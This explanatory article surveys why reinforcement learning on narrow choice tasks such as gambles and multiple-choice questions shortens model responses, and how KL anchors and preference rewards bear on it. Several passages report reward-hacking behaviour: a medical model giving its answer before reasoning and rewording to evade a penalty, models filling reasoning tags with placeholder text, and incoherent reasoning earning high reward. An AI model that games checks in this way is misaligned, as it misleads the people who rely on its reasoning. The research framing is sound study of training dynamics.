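# Length collapse in language models trained on narrow choice tasks, and how KL and preference objectives keep responses useful

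## What is a narrow choice task, and what counts as length collapse?

A language model rewarded only for picking the right option can drift toward very short responses during training. This may be harmless if users need only a single letter, but the model may also stop explaining its answers and keep its responses just as short when people ask for something else. Developers commonly counter this by penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, or by adding a reward for responses that people prefer. Evaluating either method requires some terms from reinforcement learning and a definition of collapse that does not count every short answer as a failure.

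### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a user asks a model: "I can enter one of two prize draws. Draw A pays 50 dollars with a 90% chance and otherwise nothing. Draw B pays 200 dollars with a 30% chance and otherwise nothing. I care more about a dependable payout than about the highest average. Which should I enter?" This prompt and the three responses below are invented.

> *The bare letter:* A

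> *The explained answer:* A. It pays out nine times in ten. B is worth more on average, 60 dollars against 45, but it pays nothing seven times in ten.

> *The padded answer:* There are two draws to think about here. Draw A has a prize and a chance, and Draw B also has a prize and a chance. Both the prizes and the chances matter, so it makes sense to look at both draws. (Another 150 words like this follow.) Having looked at both draws, I choose A.

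A choice task is a training task in which the model selects one of a few listed options and its reward depends only on that selection. For example, if the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, every response that selects A earns 1, whatever else it contains. Training is narrow when it consists almost entirely of choice tasks.

A response is useful to the extent that it gives the person who asked what the request needs. The explained answer is the most useful, because the reader can check its reason against their own wishes. The bare letter is terse, which is neither good nor bad in itself, since someone filling in a form might want only the letter. The padded answer contains padding, which is text that adds length but nothing the request needs.

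Answer keys for gambles usually come from a formula. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses constant absolute risk aversion, which values x dollars at −e^(−αx), with α = 0.01. This rule gives each gamble a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that the agent would consider just as good. The certainty equivalent is about 44 dollars for Draw A and about 30 for Draw B, so A is the correct answer in the key even though B has the higher average payoff.

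The prompt resembles tasks that researchers have proposed or built. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for making AI systems cautious about money, computing power and other resources, because a misaligned but cautious system would rather accept a modest, reliable payment than gamble on seizing power. In one method it describes, developers offer the model a choice, such as 4 dollars for certain or a 50% chance of 10 dollars, and train it to choose with the intended degree of caution. They then run the lottery and let the model decide how to use its winnings. The right choice is not always the safe one. With α = 0.01, the 50% chance of 10 dollars has a certainty equivalent of about 4.88 dollars, so the gamble would be the correct answer. Much of the appeal of these tasks is that they are easy to grade. A utility function determines which gamble is correct, whereas a grader may struggle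 to tell whether a model followed its instructions across millions of lines of code.

Not all experiments on such choices use a choice reward. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on low-stakes gambles and raised its rate of cautious choices at astronomically high stakes from 2% to around 70%. Their best results came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. Dhoot and colleagues report that the examples were 1,000 worked answers, so the model had a text to imitate as well as an option to pick. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses, one marked as better. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) applies DPO to lottery choices and then measures how often the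 model picks the option that a utility function ranks highest. In both methods, the example texts can influence length. Reinforcement learning on the selected option alone, which Forethought lists as a third route, supplies no such text and leaves length most vulnerable to collapse.

### How a model writes, and how reward changes it

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one and adds it to the response. The response ends when the model draws a special end-of-response token, so its length depends on the model's probabilities. If the chance of drawing that token were 5% at every step, responses would average 20 tokens; at 0.5%, they would average 200. In real models this chance varies from step to step, but training can change it just as it changes the probabilities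 of other tokens.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats a choice as a draw from a short menu of tokens, such as the option letters, and measures the model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigns to those tokens. On that view, a response can be complete after one token. Many models, however, write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A response style is a recurring way of answering, such as giving only a letter or giving reasoning followed by a letter.

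The model being trained is called the policy, a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning changes this distribution by sampling several responses to the same prompt, giving each a reward and comparing that reward with a baseline. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better the response did than expected. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, and three of four sampled responses pick A while one picks B, the average reward is 0.75. With that average as the baseline, each A response has an advantage of +0.25 and the B response has −0.75. An update then raises the probability of the tokens in the A responses and lowers the probability of those in the B response. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm common in this literature, computes its baseline from such a group of samples.

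The update gives every token in a response the same weight. If the padded answer had been among the samples, its filler sentences would have been weighted as heavily as its final letter.

The usual reward setup also doesn't penalize length. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the model receives one reward at the end of the response and zero at every earlier token. Nearly all training frameworks also set the discount factor γ to 1, which means a reward doesn't shrink when it arrives later. A correct letter therefore brings the same return after one token as after 200.

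### A two-style example

A toy case makes the pressure on length easier to calculate. Suppose that a model answers gamble prompts in only two styles.

| Style | Tokens per response | Right choices | Share at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 90% | 50% |
| Long | 200 | 80% | 50% |

At the start, the average response has 110 tokens and the average choice reward is 0.85. The short style earns 0.90 per response and the longer style earns 0.80, so training on the choice reward makes the short style more likely.

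The accuracies in this example are assumptions. The short style could be more accurate on simple gambles, where every extra line of arithmetic is another chance to make a mistake. On harder problems the long style might well be more accurate, and training would then push toward longer responses. The example also holds the accuracy of each style fixed for simplicity. In real training, the model could get better at reasoning in the long style while the share of long responses was changing.

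### Reference models, KL divergence and preference rewards

Measuring how far training has moved a policy requires something to measure from. The usual choice is a reference model, a frozen copy that developers generally take before the training in question begins. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two distributions:

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

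The KL divergence is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the two-style example, the reference model divides its responses 50/50. If the trained policy uses the short style 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If it drops the long style, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the maximum for the mix of styles. Any change of wording within a style would add to these figures.

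KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the reference model first, the 90/10 policy scores 0.51 instead of 0.37, and the policy without the long style scores infinity. Training penalties normally put the policy first. In the post-training lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert explains how to estimate this version by sampling a response from the policy, summing its tokens' log-probabilities under each model, and taking the difference between the two sums.

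A KL anchor subtracts the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the reward. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small β lets it move further away to increase reward. The policy that maximizes this penalized reward is the reference distribution with each response's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. The anchor has no term for length, so it resists shortening only to the extent that short responses were less likely under the reference model.

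A preference reward scores the whole response. It comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human judgments of which response is better and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model and train the language model to score higher. AI judgments can replace human ones. A preference reward could score the explained answer differently from the bare letter, which a choice reward cannot do. But Lambert stresses that the reward is only a proxy for what people want, and he lists length bias among the method's difficulties. A mixed objective combines the choice reward with a preference reward on general prompts.

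### Length collapse and its neighbours

Length collapse happens when responses become much shorter during training and stay short, though the task designer did not ask for this. There is no agreed threshold for how large the fall must be, but most readers would count a fall from 110 tokens to 20. Accuracy does not have to fall too. In the two-style example, a complete collapse raises the share of correct choices from 85% to 90%, so any harm from the shortening has to be measured separately.

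*Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2025), a study of reinforcement learning in very small models, uses a similar term more broadly. Its "response length collapse" includes both responses as short as 10 tokens and responses that run until they hit the length limit. Using "collapse" only for shortened responses avoids confusion, because the two failures call for opposite remedies.

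Shortening is often deliberate. A designer can set γ slightly below 1, so that the final reward shrinks with every token. At γ = 0.999, a correct 20-token response earns about 0.98 and a correct 200-token response about 0.82. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models trained with such a discount matched the accuracy of undiscounted ones on mathematics problems while writing less. The selection rule somewhat favoured this result, because the researchers considered only discounted settings that at least matched the undiscounted run's training accuracy, then chose the one with the shortest responses. Designers can also penalise length explicitly. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests one penalty that compares the length of each correct response with the typical length of correct responses to the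 same prompt. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on just eight mathematics problems cut length significantly while accuracy held steady or improved. A steep fall in length is therefore weak evidence of damage, and it is not evidence of collapse until one knows what the designer intended.

Length collapse is different from loss of diversity. Mode collapse means that a model's responses to a prompt become nearly alike, and entropy collapse means that the spread of its probabilities shrinks toward zero. If the two-style model had moved entirely to the long style, its mix of styles would have lost all its entropy while its average length rose from 110 tokens to 200. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) examines response length and response diversity as separate questions. Le and colleagues use "reward mode collapse" mostly for another problem,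 in which a small model masters an easy reward for formatting and neglects the reward for correct answers.

A model's responses can also keep their average length and become less useful, as in the padded answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that under plain GRPO, responses shrank almost to nothing and the reasoning disappeared. Under the paper's own, richer reward, but without its length penalty, responses grew out of control with no matching gain in correctness. In other work too, extra length has been a poor sign of extra reasoning. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) traced the growth in average length during one GRPO run mainly to incorrect responses, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that longer responses were more prone to error across six mathematics benchmarks. The second result is a correlation,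 and hard problems may cause both the length and the errors.

A response with a chain of thought has two lengths, that of the reasoning and that of the answer, and either can shrink alone. Suppose a response has 180 tokens of reasoning and a 20-token answer. If the answer shrinks to a single letter, the total falls from 200 tokens to 181, which looks like noise on a training chart. But a user whose interface hides the reasoning has lost 95% of the text. If the reasoning disappears and the answer stays the same, the total falls by 90%, yet the same user may notice no change until they ask a question that requires reasoning.

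## When has narrow training shortened responses, and when has it not?

Several research groups have recorded large drops in response length while training a model to pick from a short list of answers or actions. Rewarding correct answers to hard mathematics problems has often made responses longer. When training models on these choices, most researchers also rewarded the format of the response, usually by requiring reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. This rule keeps the tags in place but requires very little text between them.

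### Picking an answer from a list

In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,178 multiple-choice questions from medical board exams. Qwen2.5-3B is a 3-billion-parameter base model, which means it has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Each question had more than four options, and the training data included the correct letter but no worked reasoning to copy. A correctly formatted response earned 1 if the letter was right and 0 if it was wrong, and a badly formatted response earned −1. The researchers used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits the size of each update and uses a second trained model to estimate the baseline, and added a KL anchor to the base model.

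Length rose and fell more than once during this training. The first responses were brief and ignored the format. The model then learned the format and became wordy, and after that more concise. In the fourth of the six stages the researchers describe, it began to open its reasoning with the answer ("The correct answer is C"), and the reasoning became drastically shorter. Next it moved its step-by-step reasoning in front of the tagged section, which made responses longer again. In the last stage the reasoning returned to the tagged section in a more concise form, although some responses still gave the answer early. The drop in the fourth stage didn't last, so it was not a length collapse in the full sense.

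A response written for a user can open with the answer, as the explained answer to the gamble prompt does. In a chain of thought this is a fault, because reasoning that comes after the letter can no longer help the model pick it. Zhang and colleagues tried to penalize the habit, but the model began revealing the answer early in other wordings. They saw similar patterns in a 7-billion-parameter model. They had not seen this behaviour reported for mathematics or coding, and they suggest that listing the options in the prompt makes the shortcut possible. The odds of guessing correctly support this explanation, since a blind guess among six options is right one time in six, while a blind guess at a free-form number is almost never right. On a choice task, even an unreasoned answer therefore earns some reward from the start.

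The finished model matched a supervised baseline on held-out exam questions and beat it by about 8 percentage points on 818 health questions from a different benchmark. The baseline had learned to answer without reasoning, so the reasoning the finished model kept may explain the gap. But the two models were also trained with different methods, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

Responses shortened more abruptly in image classification. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not To Think*, trained vision-language models to classify images from a small number of training examples. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by a label, and the reward was 1 point for a correct label plus 1 for a correct format. Response length dropped sharply at particular training steps, and the accuracy reward rose significantly at the same time. This is roughly what we would expect from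 the two-style example if the short style is more accurate for the model, though the correlation doesn't establish which change caused the other. The researchers then trained a second version with a prompt that asked for only the label and a reward that required an exact match. It classified images better than the reasoning version and took much less time to train, so the lost reasoning had not been improving accuracy in this case.

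The same researchers repeated the comparison on spatial perception, visual puzzles and mathematics with pictures, using models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. They also added runs in which the model could decide for each prompt whether to reason. In those runs, responses with and without reasoning earned the same format reward, so only accuracy could make their rewards differ. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

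| Benchmark | Model size | Always reasons | Answers directly | Free to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (spatial perception) | 2B | 70.4 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| CVBench | 7B | 80.4 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| PuzzleVQA (visual puzzles) | 2B | 52.5 | 70.9 | 75.5 |
| PuzzleVQA | 7B | 66.6 | 80.7 | 85.1 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 2B | 44.9 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| MathVista | 7B | 64.6 | 59.1 | 64.7 |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 2B | 16.5 | 13.5 | 13.2 |
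| MathVision | 7B | 21.7 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

When the models were free to decide whether to reason, each run settled on a single style instead of varying it by prompt. On mathematics, the smaller model ended up answering directly and the larger one reasoning, despite the same task and reward. The researchers found that the small model's reasoning was mostly trivial and contributed little to its answers, which would explain why it lost so little by dropping it.

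But on MathVision, the small model scored about 3 points lower than the version that always reasoned. Li and colleagues note that these problems need a lot of computation and are hard to answer in one step. The answering style that worked on the training problems carried over to a benchmark where it worked less well. The loss is small, and both versions solved fewer than one problem in five, so the result is only a hint of the harm that shortening could do elsewhere.

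Text classification has produced a milder version of the same result. *GenCLS++* (2025), a study of language models as classifiers, reports that response length fluctuated during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell rapidly. Written reasoning did not seem to improve the results, so the researchers removed it from the prompt. The short responses after that change were intended and do not count as collapse.

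In a related case, *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trains a model to read several candidate solutions to a problem and produce a final answer. Responses shortened quickly during reinforcement learning at every model size. The model often filled its reasoning section by copying the placeholder from its instructions, "reasoning process here", which would pass a check for tags but gives a reader no information. A variant trained without any reasoning was only slightly less accurate. The researchers think the candidate solutions already contained most of the reasoning needed, and a similar argument could apply to any prompt that lists its possible answers.

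### Picking an action

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a task that is closer to the gamble prompt. The task is a bandit, a game in which the player picks one of several "arms" and each arm gives a random reward. The arms were named after professions, and a model with half a billion parameters trained on a choice between Teacher and Engineer, where Engineer had higher risk and higher reward. As with the two prize draws, the model made one choice and the episode ended. Its reward came from the arm it picked, apart from a penalty of 0.1 for responses that lacked the required format.

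Over 200 training steps, the reasoning shrank from 66.0 tokens to 17.6, a fall of 73%. Most of the drop came in the first 100 steps, which brought it to 25.6. The reasoning model ended close to the length of a variant that skipped reasoning, which stayed at about 12 tokens throughout. In a reversed game, where the professions paid out contrary to their usual associations, reasoning fell less, from 68.8 tokens to 30.7. The researchers take this as a sign that reasoning lasts longer when the problem requires it.

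Accuracy did not collapse with length. On a new pair of professions, Librarian and Trader, the model trained with reasoning succeeded every time, against 81% for the variant without it. On the reversed game the scores were 68% and 56%. These results, from a stabilized version of the training method, fit poorly with the simple explanation that reasoning disappears when it has no value, because reasoning added 19 points on the new pair and still shrank by almost three quarters. It may have shrunk because the reward came only from the training pair, where a model can memorize the better arm and then has little use for reasoning. Or reasoning may have helped early in training, with a few tokens being enough afterwards. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

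In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, reasoning shortened by a similar amount, from 307.1 tokens to 89.5, but the result for accuracy was different. The models with and without reasoning solved about the same share of puzzles, 21.5% and 20.7%. When Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the game's vocabulary, the model without reasoning solved more, 26.2% against 18.8%. They suspect that a reward for the final outcome is the same whether the model reasoned soundly or got lucky through trial and error. They found examples of incoherent or invented reasoning that still earned high rewards.

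A sequel, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), looked for the same pattern in larger models and more tasks. It plotted output length for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on tasks that included robot manipulation, navigation, vector drawing and spatial reasoning. Length fell in all eight plots, two of which show Sokoban under different training conditions. Many of these tasks require much more than choosing from a list, so the shortening is not limited to choice tasks.

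The researchers interpret the falling length as a symptom of "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning stops depending on the prompt. An extreme case would be a model that writes "compare the averages, then consider the risk" before every gamble, in slightly different words each time. Entropy can't detect this, because the responses to any one prompt may stay varied. The researchers instead compute how probable a piece of reasoning would be after each prompt in the training batch. The prompt that produced the reasoning should usually make it most probable, but if the model is using a template, this will happen no more often than chance, which is 1.56% of the time with 64 prompts. A measure based on this comparison had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task success across runs, while the entropy measures had slightly negative correlations.

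Length is a much weaker test for template collapse. Wang, Gui and colleagues countered this collapse by training only on prompts whose sampled responses earned varied rewards, which preserved more of the link between prompt and reasoning. In their main 3-billion-parameter setting, this filter raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%. Yet the Sokoban plot shows length falling with the filter too, so length alone evidently would not have distinguished the healthier training from the less healthy.

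Reasoning can also get worse while the model keeps writing it. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language agents on a card game where the player uses four cards to build a formula equal to 24. The reward was 10 for a correct formula and -1 for an illegal move or a wrong formula. The agent's thoughts quickly lost their variety and became wrong. At one point it proposed adding a 10 to the formula regardless of the cards on the table. The researchers call this "thought collapse" and stress that the agent kept producing thoughts throughout. Doubling the training steps and moving from a 7-billion to a 13-billion-parameter model did not fix it.

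Thought collapse also appeared under different conditions from most of the shortening described so far. Wei and colleagues saw it in the long, difficult card game but rarely in simpler ones such as blackjack, which take only a few moves and where rewarding the outcome was enough to guide training. Li and colleagues saw reasoning vanish from classification, where the model could do without it. Encouraging longer thoughts did not adequately fix the collapse in the card game. Having a second model correct the agent's thoughts at each step, and training the agent to imitate those corrections, raised the success rate from 2.5% under the outcome reward alone to 17.5%. Imitation without reinforcement learning reached 11%.

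### Rewarding the probability of a known answer

Most of these studies do not establish when in training responses begin to shorten or what causes it. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail, although its tasks are not choice tasks. The model writes a chain of thought, and the researchers compute the probability it then assigns to a reference answer. One reward is this probability, another is its logarithm, and a third is the average probability of the answer's individual tokens. For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

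Whether the reward is the probability of the reference answer or its log-probability matters a great deal when that answer is unlikely. If better reasoning raises the probability from 1% to 2%, the probability reward grows by 0.01 and the log-probability reward by 0.69. The difference is extreme for long answers. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a 50% chance has a total probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Raising every token to 51% still leaves the total effectively zero for training purposes, but increases the log-probability by almost 2.

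The researchers trained two instruction-following models with 3 billion parameters each, one Llama and one Qwen. MATH and DeepScaleR contain mathematics problems with short, checkable answers. NuminaProof contains proofs, and Alpaca contains general requests with mostly long answers. The table shows the average chain-of-thought length in tokens before and after training.

| Data and model | Before | Correct or not | Probability | Average token probability | Log-probability |
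|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama | 327 | 321 | 314 | 320 | 299 |
| MATH, Qwen | 222 | 452 | 429 | 420 | 381 |
| DeepScaleR, Llama | 355 | 295 | 340 | 336 | 437 |
| DeepScaleR, Qwen | 218 | 454 | 481 | 460 | 533 |
| NuminaProof, Llama | 474 | – | 470 | 9 | 9 |
| NuminaProof, Qwen | 226 | – | 225 | 10 | 5 |
| Alpaca, Llama | 134 | – | 59 | 9 | 14 |
| Alpaca, Qwen | 84 | – | 17 | 15 | 17 |

On the mathematics problems, reasoning under log-probability rewards became shorter and then recovered, so the final lengths do not show the dip. The probability reward and the correct-or-not reward produced no dip. On the long-answer data, the reasoning shrank almost to nothing and stayed there. The length counts include formatting tokens, and a response with no reasoning has a length of 5 tokens, so the final figure for Qwen on proofs means the chain of thought was empty.

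Training with a plain probability reward barely changed the length of reasoning on the proofs because the reward was so close to zero that the model learned almost nothing. Its performance barely changed either. The stable length is therefore not evidence that this reward protects reasoning. On Alpaca, where the same reward did change the models, their reasoning became much shorter.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation for the shortening, but they found a likely trigger. Before training, longer chains of thought tended to go with a lower log-probability of the correct answer, on both mathematics and proofs, while the plain probability showed no such correlation. Training on the log-probability would therefore favour short reasoning from the first step. This explains the dip in length but not the recovery on mathematics. The researchers suggest that long reasoning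 may need more training before it helps, or that a long answer gives the model room to reason internally as it writes.

A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for chains of thought below a set length both kept the reasoning long, but they also reduced performance. Without these penalties, the models that had dropped their reasoning scored about as well as models trained directly on the reference answers. Models that first practiced writing answers after a chain of thought kept their reasoning long, but they still only matched direct training. The result may depend on the amount of computation, because an earlier group that trained about ten times as long with a similar reward eventually beat direct training on long answers.

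The trigger is the part most likely to apply to choice tasks. A choice reward also affects the reasoning only through the answer, so a model whose longer attempts happen to pick the wrong option more often will receive the same early push toward brevity. The near-total loss of reasoning on proofs is less likely to apply, because the answer to a choice task is a single letter, much closer to the short answers in MATH. Correct-or-not rewards most resemble a choice reward, and nothing in their column looks like a collapse.

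### Rewards that made responses longer

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, is the best-known example of responses growing longer during training. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with a rule that checks the final answer and no examples of reasoning to imitate. Med-RLVR is based on this recipe. Li and colleagues contrast the sudden drops in their classification runs with the gradual increase in response length that DeepSeek observed on mathematics problems. The classification and medical studies show that a very similar recipe can shorten responses when the task changes.

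In the study by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the correct-or-not reward on MATH lengthened the Qwen model's reasoning from 222 tokens to 452 and raised its success rate from 21% to 56% when it wrote the most probable token at each step. The Llama model improved from 17% to 43% under the same reward and wrote about as much as before. On the DeepScaleR problems, its reasoning became about 17% shorter while its success rate nearly tripled. A correctness reward on mathematics therefore doesn't guarantee longer responses, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* also found with its eight training problems.

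Responses can grow longer even when a model starts out answering without extended reasoning. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that rewarding correct final answers moved such a model toward its "THINK" mode, in which it reasons at length. The researchers asked the original model to judge how much each sampled response resembled that mode. Correct responses were more THINK-like 57.8% of the time when only one response in a group was correct, and 40.5% of the time when four were. Success was therefore more often associated with something like reasoning on prompts that the model seldom got right, and those rare successes receive the largest advantages.

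### The cases side by side

The mathematics runs by Li and colleagues suggest that whether a model's reasoning raises its reward on the training prompts predicts shortening better than difficulty alone. Reasoning raised the reward of the 7-billion-parameter model, which continued to reason, but not that of the 2-billion-parameter model, which stopped. Difficult tasks have also led to shortening elsewhere. Medical board questions are hard, but reasoning about them still went through a phase of drastic shortening. Sokoban was hard for a model that solved a fifth of the puzzles, and its reasoning shrank by 71%.

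None of these studies tests the whole question directly. A direct test would train a model on a pure choice reward, track its response length on both the choice prompts and unrelated requests, and repeat the run with a KL anchor and with a preference reward. The RAGEN bandit experiment comes closest to the first part, but it used a very small model, added a format penalty and took its measurements from the game itself.

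| Study | Task | Reward | What happened to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (Med-RLVR) | Medical multiple choice | Correct letter, with a format penalty | Fell drastically in mid-training, then partly recovered |
| Li and colleagues | Image classification | Correct label plus correct format | Dropped sharply at certain steps |
| *GenCLS++* | Text classification | Correct label | Fluctuated, sometimes fell rapidly |
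| Wang and colleagues (2025) | Two-armed bandit | Payout, with a format penalty | Reasoning fell from 66 tokens to 18 |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | Sokoban | Puzzle outcome, with a format penalty | Reasoning fell from 307 tokens to 90 |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | Seven agent and spatial tasks | Task outcome | Fell on every task |
| Wei and colleagues | Card game with a target of 24 | Correct formula, with a penalty for errors | Agent kept writing, but its thoughts became repetitive and wrong |
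| Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Mathematics with short answers | Correct or not | Doubled for Qwen, flat or slightly down for Llama |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Mathematics with short answers | Log-probability of the answer | Dipped, then recovered |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Proofs and general requests | Log-probability of the answer | Reasoning almost disappeared |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Mathematics | Correct final answer | Grew gradually |
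| *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* | Problems with checkable answers | Correct final answer | Moved toward the long-reasoning mode |

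## Why does a reward for the choice alone leave length unprotected?

The bare letter, the explained answer and the padded answer to the gamble prompt all receive the same choice reward because they all select A. If a model drops its explanation and still picks A, its reward and advantage stay the same.

### Text before the answer and text after it

The explained answer begins with the letter, and a language model cannot revise a token it has already written, so the reward is fixed before the model writes its explanation. Training still adjusts the probabilities of the later words, because every token in the response carries the same advantage. But the probability of each possible continuation rises when the model samples it and falls when the model samples a different one, and these changes cancel over many samples. The choice reward therefore doesn't consistently push the model to keep,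 lengthen or drop the explanation.

Text before the answer can affect the reward only by changing the choice. If a paragraph of reasoning raises the chance of picking A from 80% to 90%, it adds 0.10 to the expected reward. A few words of private shorthand with the same effect would add just as much. A clear explanation of a choice the model would have made anyway adds nothing, even if the user needs it. The reward therefore gives reasoning some protection on prompts where it improves the choice, but even there the protection can disappear if the model opens its reasoning with the answer, as the model in Med-RLVR did.

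### How mean length changes

A simple model of training shows when this leads to shorter responses. Suppose that a policy has several response styles. Style i has share p_i, average length L_i and average reward r_i, and the average reward over all styles is r̄. Assume that each style grows in proportion to its advantage:

dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄)

Mean length is Σ p_i L_i. If the length of each style stays fixed, only the shares can change it, so

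d(mean length)/dt = Σ p_i (r_i − r̄) L_i = Cov(length, reward)

The last step uses the definition of covariance. The covariance between length and reward is positive when longer responses tend to earn more reward and negative when they tend to earn less. Whenever it is negative, mean length falls, even though the reward does not include length.

In the two-style example, the short style has 20 tokens and earns 0.90, and the long style has 200 tokens and earns 0.80. With equal shares, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (20 − 200) × (0.90 − 0.80) = −4.5. The odds of the short style over the long one grow as e^(0.1t), which gives these figures:

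| Units of training | Short style's share | Mean length | Mean reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 110 | 0.850 | −4.5 |
| 10 | 73% | 68.4 | 0.873 | −3.5 |
| 20 | 88% | 41.5 | 0.888 | −1.9 |
| 30 | 95% | 28.5 | 0.895 | −0.8 |

After 30 units, the odds are about 20 to 1. Length has fallen by 74%, while accuracy has risen by 4.5 percentage points. The fall in length slows because fewer long responses are left to replace.

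This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes fixed styles, exact averages instead of samples, no KL anchor and no length-dependent terms in the loss. The unit of training in the table is also arbitrary. It equals one step in the step-by-step version of the update from *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, a 2019 paper on learning in games. Each step multiplies every action's probability by e raised to that action's value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

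The growth assumption is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, and it has some basis in real training methods. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that a PPO update takes this form in the continuous-time limit if the true value of each action is known. In practice, training can only estimate that value.

A more general rule holds without the growth assumption. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) divide each response's probability after an update by its probability before. The change in a trait's average equals the covariance of that ratio with the trait, as long as the trait depends only on the prompt and the response. Length meets this condition because a 20-token response has 20 tokens whichever version of the model wrote it. Biologists call this rule the Price equation, and *The Price equation program* (2018)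 describes its wide use in the study of natural selection.

Soubki and colleagues tested the rule on a choice task, but measured the influence of suggested answers instead of length. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on four-option arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the suggestion had almost no effect by the end of training. The covariance estimate came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. Training can thus strengthen a habit that the reward ignores because the habit happens to accompany correct answers, and it could strengthen brevity in the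 same way. Soubki and colleagues describe the rule as a way to account for changes between checkpoints. It can't predict a whole training run, because the covariance changes as the model learns.

### What makes long responses earn more or less

Whether longer responses earn more reward depends first on whether the question needs reasoning. Methods such as GRPO compute the baseline separately for each prompt, so the relevant comparison is between responses to the same prompt. A negative correlation between length and reward across a whole dataset may only mean that hard questions produce responses that are both long and wrong.

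Correct guesses reduce the reward advantage of long reasoning, especially when there are few options. Suppose the short style solves 20% of questions outright, the long style solves 60%, and both guess at random among k options on the rest. The long style then scores (0.60 − 0.20) × (1 − 1/k) higher on average. With ten options, the long style scores 0.64 and the short style 0.28, a lead of 0.36. With two options, as in most gamble prompts, the scores are 0.80 and 0.60, and the lead falls to 0.20.

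Random guessing alone can't reverse the long style's lead, but it makes a reversal easier. Long responses are more likely to hit the token limit before they reach an answer, and they may also break the required format. If a failed response earns 0, the long style falls behind once more than 25% of its responses fail in the two-option case, or more than 56% in the ten-option case. A format penalty below 0 would lower both thresholds.

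Real models guess unevenly because some wrong options are easy to rule out. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (rewards a program can check), represents the chance of a correct choice after flawed reasoning as (1 − λ)s + λ/n. The number of options is n, the weight on random guessing is λ, and s measures how strongly the model favours the correct option over the wrong ones despite the flawed reasoning. Weak distractors, which are wrong options that few test-takers would choose, raise s. Adding options reduces only the λ/n term.

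To separate the two effects, the researchers removed wrong options from ten-option questions in MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark. They trained two models, with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with a very weak KL anchor. In some runs, each question kept only the correct answer and one wrong option. The researchers chose that wrong option by sampling eight responses per question and counting how often the model picked each one. The table shows accuracy on 1,413 separate ten-option questions.

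| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B | Response length in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, weakest distractor | 49.4% | 39.9% | Shorter |
| Two options, random distractor | 52.4% | 46.7% | – |
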